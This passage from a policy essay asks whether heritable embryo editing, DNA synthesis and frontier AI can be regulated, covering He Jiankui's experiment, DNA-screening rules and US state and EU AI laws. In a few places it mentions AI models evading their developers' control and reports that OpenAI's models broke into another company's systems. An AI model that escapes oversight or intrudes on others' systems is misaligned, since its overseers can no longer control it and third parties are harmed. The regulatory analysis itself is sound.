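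AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years and is little guide to whether one could last 1,000. Sandberg considers the longer term and discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If this is even roughly true, he expects somebody to develop cheap and deadly technologies sooner or later, whatever the law says. The two positions are compatible, since a ban could last 50 years and still fail eventually. Such a ban may be worthwhile if people use the time to develop vaccines, secure software or other defences.

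## Genetic engineering: heritable editing and made-to-order DNA

According to premise 6, genetic engineering shares the features that made older technologies hard to regulate, but this is truer of some kinds than others. Heritable genome editing can produce a child only if a fertility clinic and a willing mother take part. Hundreds of companies sell made-to-order DNA as an ordinary laboratory product, and someone could misuse it to help start an epidemic. Most governments prohibit heritable editing but have largely left DNA sellers to regulate themselves.

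### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, created the first children with edited genomes. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team fertilised the women's eggs in a laboratory and injected them with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the CCR5 gene. Most strains of HIV need the protein this gene encodes to enter human cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls in October 2018, and another gave birth to one child in 2019.

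The experiment had little medical purpose. Clinics can already keep an infected father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation. In one of the twins, the editing altered only one of her two copies of the gene, so she probably gained no resistance to the virus.

China already had rules against this. A 2003 health ministry standard prohibited clinics from altering the genes of human embryos for reproduction. Stem cell research guidelines from the same year barred scientists from keeping research embryos for more than 14 days or implanting them. But these were ministerial documents without criminal penalties of their own, and the main regulation on fertility clinics set fines of up to 30,000 yuan, or about $4,300.

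He Jiankui's team got around the rules by fraud. They forged an ethics approval. Because men with HIV could not get fertility treatment in China, other men took the blood tests in their place. Doctors then implanted the embryos without knowing they had been edited.

No inspector noticed the trial, which He Jiankui entered in a public Chinese registry only in November 2018, after the twins' birth. A journalist at MIT Technology Review found the entry and published the story on 25 November, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, and He confirmed the births in videos on YouTube. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the first pregnancy, but none had made this public.

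In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. It gave one collaborator two years and another a suspended 18-month sentence. China had no specific law against implanting edited embryos, so the court convicted them of practising medicine without a licence.

A new article of China's criminal code, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones. These penalties are not much harsher than the sentence He Jiankui received. The main improvement is that the law now prohibits the act explicitly. The old offence applied only to people without a medical licence, so it might not have covered a qualified fertility doctor who did the same thing.

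The new law's clear threat of prison might have deterred He Jiankui. He was nearly certain to be detected, because he wanted to be famous for the experiment and always planned to announce it. But the penalty on paper at the time was small, and he seems to have expected praise. The threat of prison would do less to deter someone who meant to keep the births secret.

Punishment also came too late to protect the children, whose altered genes nobody can change back. To prevent the harm, the authorities would have had to act at the clinic, by requiring registration before treatment and checking each approval with the ethics committee that supposedly gave it. They could then have discovered the forgery before the embryos were implanted.

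Scientists who ask for permission are easier to stop. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced a plan to edit embryos so that deaf couples could have hearing children. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and no such birth is known.

### What national laws prohibit

The best-known survey of national rules is *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and three colleagues. They searched for relevant laws, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties in 106 countries and found some in 96. They counted rules on laboratory research with edited embryos separately from rules on using such embryos to start a pregnancy.

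| Use of edited embryos | Prohibited | Explicitly permitted | No clear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 23 countries | 11 countries | 62 countries |
| Starting a pregnancy | 75 countries, five of them with possible exceptions | None | 21 countries |

These figures show broad disapproval, but they are weaker evidence of enforcement, because the survey counted guidelines alongside criminal laws. China's 2003 rules were also a prohibition. Countries that don't explicitly permit heritable editing don't necessarily ban it. A company looking for somewhere to work could consider the 21 countries without a clear rule, the ten without any relevant document, and the five with possible exceptions (Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates).

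Prohibitions on changing the human germline predate He's experiment. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* describes a survey of 14 countries that allowed research on embryonic stem cells. All but the United States prohibited germline changes.

Since 2020 China has added its criminal penalty, while South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines appeared to allow heritable editing under strict conditions. Legal scholars disagreed about whether South Africa's health law permits it. There is still no binding international rule. The World Health Organization published a framework for governing human genome editing in 2021 and recommended a review within three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* reports that no review had appeared by the end of 2025, and calls the global rules fragmented and largely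 voluntary.

Britain has the clearest arrangement. A single regulator licenses every fertility clinic and every laboratory that works with human embryos. Scientists may edit embryos for research if they have a licence and destroy them within 14 days, but implanting an edited embryo in a woman is a crime.

### The American budget clause

The United States has no law that simply forbids the practice. It gets nearly the same result through its budget:

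1. Under federal law, nobody may test a new drug or biological product on people without an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency treats an edited embryo intended for pregnancy as such a product.
2. An applicant for an exemption can normally start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects.
3. Since December 2015, Congress has put a clause in each annual spending law that forbids the FDA to use its money even to acknowledge an application involving heritable changes. By law, the agency has never received it.
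4. The 30 days therefore never begin, and any attempt to start a pregnancy is illegal.

The clause works as a ban, but Congress has to renew it regularly. If it lapsed, the FDA could still reject every application, so heritable editing would not immediately become legal. While the clause is in force, the agency cannot tell companies what evidence of safety it would want or examine the evidence they already have.

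The clause also doesn't restrict laboratory research. A separate budget rule bars federal money for research that destroys embryos, so private investors pay for this work, and it isn't subject to the oversight that comes with federal grants. American law therefore regulates pregnancies more strictly than the experiments that lead up to them.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

In 2025 the press reported on three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, that wanted to edit embryos for use in pregnancies. Two have since closed. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, neither announced a scientific breakthrough. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money, and Manhattan Genomics dissolved after its founders, Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli, disagreed about where the company should operate.

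Preventive, based in San Francisco, has raised nearly $30 million. Its investors include Sam Altman of OpenAI, his husband, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company has considered working in countries with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates, according to press reports summarised in Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its safety results, good or bad, before it considers clinical trials.

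Tie has started another company, Origin Genomics, with laboratories in New York. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes its work. Couples with inherited diseases donate embryos, and the company's scientists extract stem cells from the embryos to test which editing tools correct the mutation safely. Tie hopes the data will eventually win over regulators in other countries and persuade Congress to drop the budget clause.

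So far, the ban seems to have slowed these companies without stopping them. A product that is illegal to sell at home is hard to finance, but Preventive found investors. None of the companies has said it will ignore the law. They want either to change it or to work elsewhere.

### Should countries permit it?

Tie argues that if editing can be proved safe and could help hundreds of millions of people with genetic diseases, it would be unethical not to pursue it. Far fewer people need it, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have healthy children by testing embryos and implanting an unaffected one.

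Suppose one parent carries a single copy of a mutation that causes disease, as with Huntington's. Each embryo then has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. With *n* embryos, the chance that at least one is free of the mutation is:

1 − (1/2)^*n*

If each embryo has a 50% chance of being unaffected, the chance that at least one is unaffected is about 88% with three embryos and 98% with six. If a disease requires two copies of a variant, one from each parent, a couple who each carry one copy can expect three-quarters of their embryos to be unaffected. Testing cannot help the rare couples whose embryos would all have the disease, such as couples in which both partners have cystic fibrosis.

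Editing might also help a larger group of couples, those who get only one or two healthy embryos. Many healthy embryos never lead to a birth, so these couples may still end up childless. NPR interviewed a woman with a hereditary condition that leads to bowel cancer. After several rounds of fertility treatment, she and her husband got one healthy embryo but lost the pregnancy. If editing reliably repaired the affected half of a couple's embryos, it would double the number they could use.

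The safety of embryo editing is difficult to prove. An editing tool may cut DNA at places other than the target, and it may change some cells of an embryo and miss others. Testing a few cells cannot rule out a fault in the rest, and testing all of them would destroy the embryo. Newer methods such as base editing and prime editing are more precise than the one He Jiankui used, but NPR reports that most scientists still consider it premature to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Doctors can try a body-cell therapy on a few patients before they treat many, but some effects of embryo editing might appear only after decades or in the next generation.

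Scientists have disagreed for years about whether to pause heritable editing or work towards using it carefully. After He's announcement, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit said that clinical trials were too risky "at this time" but that it was time to define a responsible path towards them. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* contrasts this with a 2019 article in *Nature*, in which leading scientists, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called for a moratorium on heritable editing while supporting laboratory research. In 2020 an international commission of scientific academies outlined a possible path, in which a country that chose to allow heritable editing would at first limit it to serious single-gene diseases and to couples who had little or no chance of having a healthy child by other means.

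In May 2025 two scientific societies, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing, which they considered unsafe and without a convincing medical need. These groups also have a professional reason to want a pause, because they represent many people who develop body-cell therapies, and another scandal over babies could hurt that field. That does not make their safety concerns wrong. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, fears a similar setback for embryo editing itself if companies rush and make a mistake.

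Many opponents worry less about the use of gene editing against disease than about the enhancement that could follow. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, thinks the companies are really in the business of "baby" improvement, whatever their stated aims. Tie denies this about Origin. Some supporters do want improvement. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025, where some attendees were openly interested in making people smarter and stronger as well as healthier.

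Whether treatment would lead to enhancement probably depends on who regulates the clinics. American companies already sell embryo tests for predicted IQ and height. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for conditions its regulator has approved. In 2015 it also legalised mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's egg to replace faulty DNA outside the cell nucleus. The regulator approves each patient individually, and doctors reported the first eight babies in 2025. This suggests that a country can permit a narrow heritable change without losing control of it, if its regulator is strong enough to refuse most requests. The United States has no comparable body for fertility treatment, so deleting the budget clause would not give it the British system.

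### How clinics and patients move abroad

Mitochondrial donation also shows how a clinic can avoid a national rule. In 2016 the New York doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy after such a procedure. The parents were Jordanian and had lost two children to an inherited disease. Zhang's team created the embryo in New York and implanted it in Mexico, which had no specific law against the procedure. The budget clause covers mitochondrial donation. The FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure in 2017, when the boy was more than a year old.

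Embryo editing would be just as easy to move. Clinics routinely freeze embryos and ship them across borders. A company could do its research in a country where laboratory work is legal and open a clinic in another. Patients would need to travel only for the implantation, and no border officer could tell by looking at a pregnant woman that she was carrying an edited embryo. R. Alta Charo, an American bioethicist who advises government agencies and companies, told NPR that she is "very concerned about genome-editing tourism."

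The gaps that would make this possible are unlikely to close soon. Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019), in *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, argue that countries' laws differ because their values and health systems differ, which makes it hard to agree on a single international rule.

A country can try to apply its laws to citizens abroad. In 2024 Italy made it a crime for Italians to use a surrogate mother in another country, even where surrogacy is legal. A similar law on heritable editing would deter some parents and many doctors, who need a licence when they return. It would be harder to enforce than the Italian ban, because a surrogate birth leaves documents, while an edited gene may look like a natural one. Enforcing it would also mean separating young children from a parent.

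Clinic tourism weakens the ban, but the damage is limited because each child requires a separate, expensive treatment. If ten couples a year found a clinic abroad, those ten families would bear most of the risk. The children may be seriously wronged, but such small numbers give a government time to react, so even partial containment is very useful.

### Why DNA suppliers are a choke point

Few laboratories make long pieces of DNA themselves. Scientists usually send the sequence to a specialised company, which builds the DNA chemically and posts it to them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that researchers still regard this step as the key point for intercepting misuse.

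Suppliers are easier to regulate than individual researchers. Roughly 180,000 people have published regularly on genetic techniques, by Sotos's count, but there are only about 700 known suppliers. A fine is also more likely to deter a supplier than a determined attacker.

DNA synthesis screening consists of checks on what a customer orders and who is ordering. In outline, it works like this:

1. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of genes from dangerous microbes and toxins.
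2. It confirms the identity of the customer, whatever the order contains.
3. If the sequence matches something dangerous, the staff check that the customer works for a genuine institution and has a legitimate use for it.
4. The supplier then ships, delays or refuses the order, and may report it to the authorities.

Recent standards largely agree on this approach, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. It keeps costs down by reserving the closest scrutiny for a small share of orders, but false alarms are still a burden. Suppose one order in a million is malicious and the software flags it along with 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to investigate about 10,000 customers to find one attacker, or about 1,000 if the software flagged only 0.1% of harmless orders. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls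 the customer check the hardest part of screening.

Most large suppliers already do all this voluntarily, and many belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. According to ChinaTalk, firms with about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen their orders. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify from public information.

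Both figures can be right, since a few big companies make most of the DNA and some small ones may screen without advertising it. For security, the number of suppliers that screen matters more than their capacity. Even if 80% of sales come from companies that screen, malicious customers can look for one that doesn't, so the most careless company largely determines how well the system protects everyone. Screening also has technical limits, and in researchers' tests some orders that should have been stopped got through.

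Competition also discourages DNA suppliers from screening orders. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, because careful companies pay for a protection that careless ones undermine. Some suppliers are therefore asking for regulation. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, the head of a DNA company, writes that competitors may win orders by not screening, and calls for national standards with real consequences.

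In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory DNA synthesis screening, together with leaders of American DNA manufacturers (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The AI companies are asking for a rule whose cost would fall on another industry. Their support is still useful, but it is better evidence of how they see the danger than of their willingness to accept rules themselves. The DNA manufacturers' signatures are better evidence that the burden is tolerable, though Mehta and Hopkins warn that big suppliers can absorb the cost more easily than small ones and may gain from rules that keep competitors out.

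### What the law requires

American policy began in 2010, when the health department issued voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers. In April 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research money. Scientists with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers that screened sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. A stricter minimum of 50 would follow in October 2026.

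President Trump interrupted this plan with an executive order on 5 May 2025, which required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and strengthen enforcement. The order was also meant to extend screening to research without federal money, which makes up an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

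NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier has to:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
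- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. NIST will also independently test suppliers and their software rather than rely on the suppliers' claims. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

This is a real advance on the 2024 framework, but it does not cover private buyers, so a supplier with only private customers does not have to screen anyone. The executive order's wider aim therefore remains unfulfilled. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether the money will arrive. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that people can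 make a dangerous microbe without ordering synthetic DNA.

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would also create a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation, because unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

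Other governments have done less so far:

| Jurisdiction | Rules in force in late 2026 | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding on recipients of federal research money, in stages until October 2027 | Bills to cover all suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Government considering a law |
| European Union | No common screening duty | Biotech Act, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
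| China | No national screening duty | No known proposal for one |

British guidance says suppliers should verify the customer's identity for each order and ask customers to update their information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The guidance is voluntary. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers may amend existing laws to make screening compulsory.

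The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025. It would require every company that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, and member states would audit them. Full negotiations between the EU's institutions had not started by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027. France lists synthetic DNA among its controlled biological materials but has issued no guidance on screening, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

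China matters most among the countries without a screening rule because it has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Some of the largest, including BGI and GenScript, belong to the industry consortium and have promised to screen orders. ChinaTalk argues that parts of China's Biosecurity Law could be read as calling for screening, and that the government has its own reasons to support it because it doesn't want another pandemic to start in China. ChinaTalk also argues that cooperation would be easier on screening than on arms control. A country that screens its orders protects itself even if its rival does not, so neither has to wait for proof that the other is complying.

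American rules may reach some foreign suppliers even without a treaty. Buyers in the United States make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and a foreign company that wants their business would have to screen. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. They made this estimate before the November policy, which covers only part of the American market. Covering half of orders would also reduce the total risk by less than half, because a malicious customer would be more likely to choose a supplier the requirements don't reach.

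### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. It weakens the choke point because there may be no outside supplier to screen each order. A regulator would have to monitor every laboratory that owns a synthesiser instead of a few hundred companies, and owners can resell them.

The danger is limited for now. According to ChinaTalk, benchtop machines "are not yet magic pathogen printers", and commercial suppliers still have an advantage in cost and in the length of DNA they can make. That advantage may shrink as the machines improve, so it makes sense to regulate them before they become common.

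The obvious solution is to move the point of control from the sellers of DNA to the makers of the machines that synthesise it. Under the new American policy, federally funded laboratories may buy only machines that run a job after verified screening software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. The proposed EU act would also require machines to include screening.

California passed its own law, AB 1864, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026). The May version would have barred companies from making or selling benchtop machines in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal framework (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers*, 2026). The White House replaced that framework five weeks after the governor signed the law. A state that ties its law to a federal document can easily end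 up enforcing an outdated standard.

None of this deals with the machines that laboratories already own. Gronvall points out that the federal policy applies only to new machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. As with published encryption programs, restricting future sales does not remove what people already have, although synthesisers, unlike programs, wear out and need supplies.

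### Comparison with the older technologies

Heritable editing and made-to-order DNA meet Sandberg's three conditions for a successful ban to different degrees.

| Case | Large, visible infrastructure | Weak demand | Single point of decision and enforcement | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable editing | Partly; it needs a fertility clinic, but an ordinary one will do | Yes for now; most couples can use embryo testing | No; separate national laws | Three known children, all from one experiment |
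| Made-to-order DNA | Partly; about 700 suppliers, plus benchtop machines | No for DNA in general; yes for its most dangerous sequences | No; national rules and a voluntary industry protocol | Most capacity screened, but many suppliers with no visible screening |

Heritable editing is most like reproductive cloning, which also faces separate national bans and weak demand. Demand is the condition most likely to change. If companies could use editing to safely raise children's IQ, far more parents would want it than the few couples who need it to avoid passing on a disease, and some country would probably let a clinic provide it. The bans' success so far is therefore weak evidence that they would hold if the technology worked well.

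Regulators cannot realistically ban made-to-order DNA, because nearly all of biology uses it. They have to allow most orders and stop the tiny fraction that are dangerous. Chemical weapons inspectors do something similar when they visit ordinary factories, but a microbe, unlike a chemical, can multiply. Screening that stops 95% of dangerous orders would be excellent by the standards of most regulation. Whether it is good enough depends on how many people try to order dangerous DNA, and on how many of them could turn the DNA that gets through into a living microbe.

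Premise 6 is much stronger for made-to-order DNA than for heritable editing. But the worst gaps in DNA screening exist because governments have not required it, which does not prove that regulation would fail. If the United States, the EU and China legally required every supplier to screen orders, far fewer suppliers would sell DNA without screening, and most of the industry already pays for it.

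## Advanced AI: rules for the largest developers

Premise 6 holds for AI only if AGI is hard to regulate for the same reasons as encryption or illegal drugs. No law regulates AGI as such, but several now regulate the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies that train them. These laws are a first test of how much control governments have while the leading models still come from a few large data centres.

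### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained such a model and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each of them has to:

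- publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and then follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model, with a summary of its risk assessments
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
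- let employees who work on these risks report dangers without retaliation

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

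Under SB 53, the company writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking the framework or lying about it. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act requires the same frameworks and model reports as California and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). But New York will have a specialised regulator, a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The department can enforce the act and write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Large developers must register with the department before they develop,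 deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they share the cost of running the scheme (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*).

Illinois passed the third such law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027 and, like the other two, relies on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). From 2028 it will also require an independent audit of every large developer each year, which no other state does. California's legislators dropped a proposed audit requirement from SB 53 and raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In September 2026 the state began to regulate AI auditors instead. Developers do not have to hire one, but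 an audit may reduce their liability if someone sues (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026)).

The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the list. Since August 2025 the developers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

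| Law | Trigger | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for not registering |
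| EU, AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What a million-dollar fine deters

A fine deters a company only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 17 hours.

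Suppose a company has promised in its framework to finish a safety test before releasing a new model, and the model will raise its revenue by 10%. If its annual revenue is $500 million, each day of delay costs about $137,000. The company would gain by waiting up to about a week to avoid a certain fine of $1 million, but if the chance of the fine were 10%, even one day would cost too much. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose about $5.5 million a day, so avoiding even a certain $1 million fine would not be worth a five-hour delay. The EU's maximum fine for the larger company is $600 million, which would justify a delay of 109 days if the fine were certain and 11 days if its chance were 10%.

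New York's legislature originally set fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final version cut them to $1 million and $3 million (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026)). Even the original amounts would have been small for the biggest developers. California's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents and publish basic facts about its frontier models but faces no fine if it doesn't.

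The fines are still probably large enough to make companies disclose what they do, though not to make them delay a valuable product. Most of the duties take little work to meet, and California's legislators noted in the statute that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. If a company saves only some staff time by not publishing one, *G* is small and a $1 million fine is more than enough to deter it. Fines for several violations can also add up, and a company that a state attorney general has sued may lose customers and investors.

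A company can also drop a burdensome promise without breaking the law, because SB 53 lets it change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026 after its models had broken into another company's systems, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The statute allows such a revision to make the rules stricter or looser.

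### Federal attempts to override the states

Developers would prefer one national rule to several state ones, and the Trump administration has tried to stop the states. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) recounts that SB 53 came after Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate had removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, to be enforced through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act that month anyway (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which only Congress or a court can set aside.

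The two sides were still far apart in late September 2026. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes company heads going to Washington to endorse self-regulation while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding on California's latest AI bills.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would settle the conflict differently. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill would turn the California and New York requirements into federal law and add a power to shut down models in an emergency. The very largest companies would need a licence. In return, the states would permanently lose the power to regulate these matters. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would enforce the law, and nobody else could act if that official did nothing.

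The FRONTIER Act would meet Sandberg's condition of a single point of decision and enforcement, but both would then depend on one political appointee. With several state regulators, a company has to satisfy the strictest of them, and one can act when another fails to. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal law with at least five elements but opposes broad preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws.

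The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would instead outlaw AI systems far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is the only one of these measures meant to prevent more advanced AI from being built. The ban would be very hard to draft well, because a narrow list of precursors might miss a dangerous system and a broad one would cover existing products. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

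That month Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. This target fits Sandberg's conditions better, since only a few companies could attempt it soon and they would need a lot of hardware. California may regulate it first. On 18 November, experts whom Newsom had convened recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and to order a dangerous model shut down immediately, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The two federal bills expire in January 2027 unless their sponsors reintroduce them in the new Congress.

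### The compute threshold as a choke point

The American laws all assume that dangerous models are expensive to train. Before training begins, a company knows roughly how many operations it will use, so it can tell whether the law will apply. About 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed would need 100 days to perform 10^26 operations. Few organisations own that many, so a regulator can leave everyone else alone.

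The number of models above a fixed line grows as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this growth in four steps:

1. They projected the total computing power used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year.
2. They assigned 40% of it to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They estimated the share of that training compute that the largest run would take each year. They started from past shares, mostly between 10% and 50%, and allowed for more companies training at the largest scale.
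4. They divided the compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, and counted the models above each line.

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two of them with more than 10^26. The median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 (90% range: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% range: 45 to 148).

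The number of models above the fixed threshold rises quickly because of the pattern in step 4. The models in each tenfold size band together received about ten times as much compute as those in the band below, so each band contained roughly the same number of models. When the largest training run grows tenfold, one more full band of models exceeds the threshold.

The number of models a regulator would have to supervise differs from these totals. The totals include some models that will be available only in countries outside the law's reach. But the forecast relies on a database of notable models that omits many lesser ones, and it doesn't account for companies that modify someone else's model.

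Kumar and Manning worried that governments would have too many models to supervise. By late 2026 there was also evidence that some of the most capable models fall below the compute threshold. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports that many used far fewer.

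By 2025, a model's size was no longer a reliable guide to its ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Continuing the company's earlier trend would have taken about 10^27 operations (Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found ways to improve models after pretraining that took less compute.

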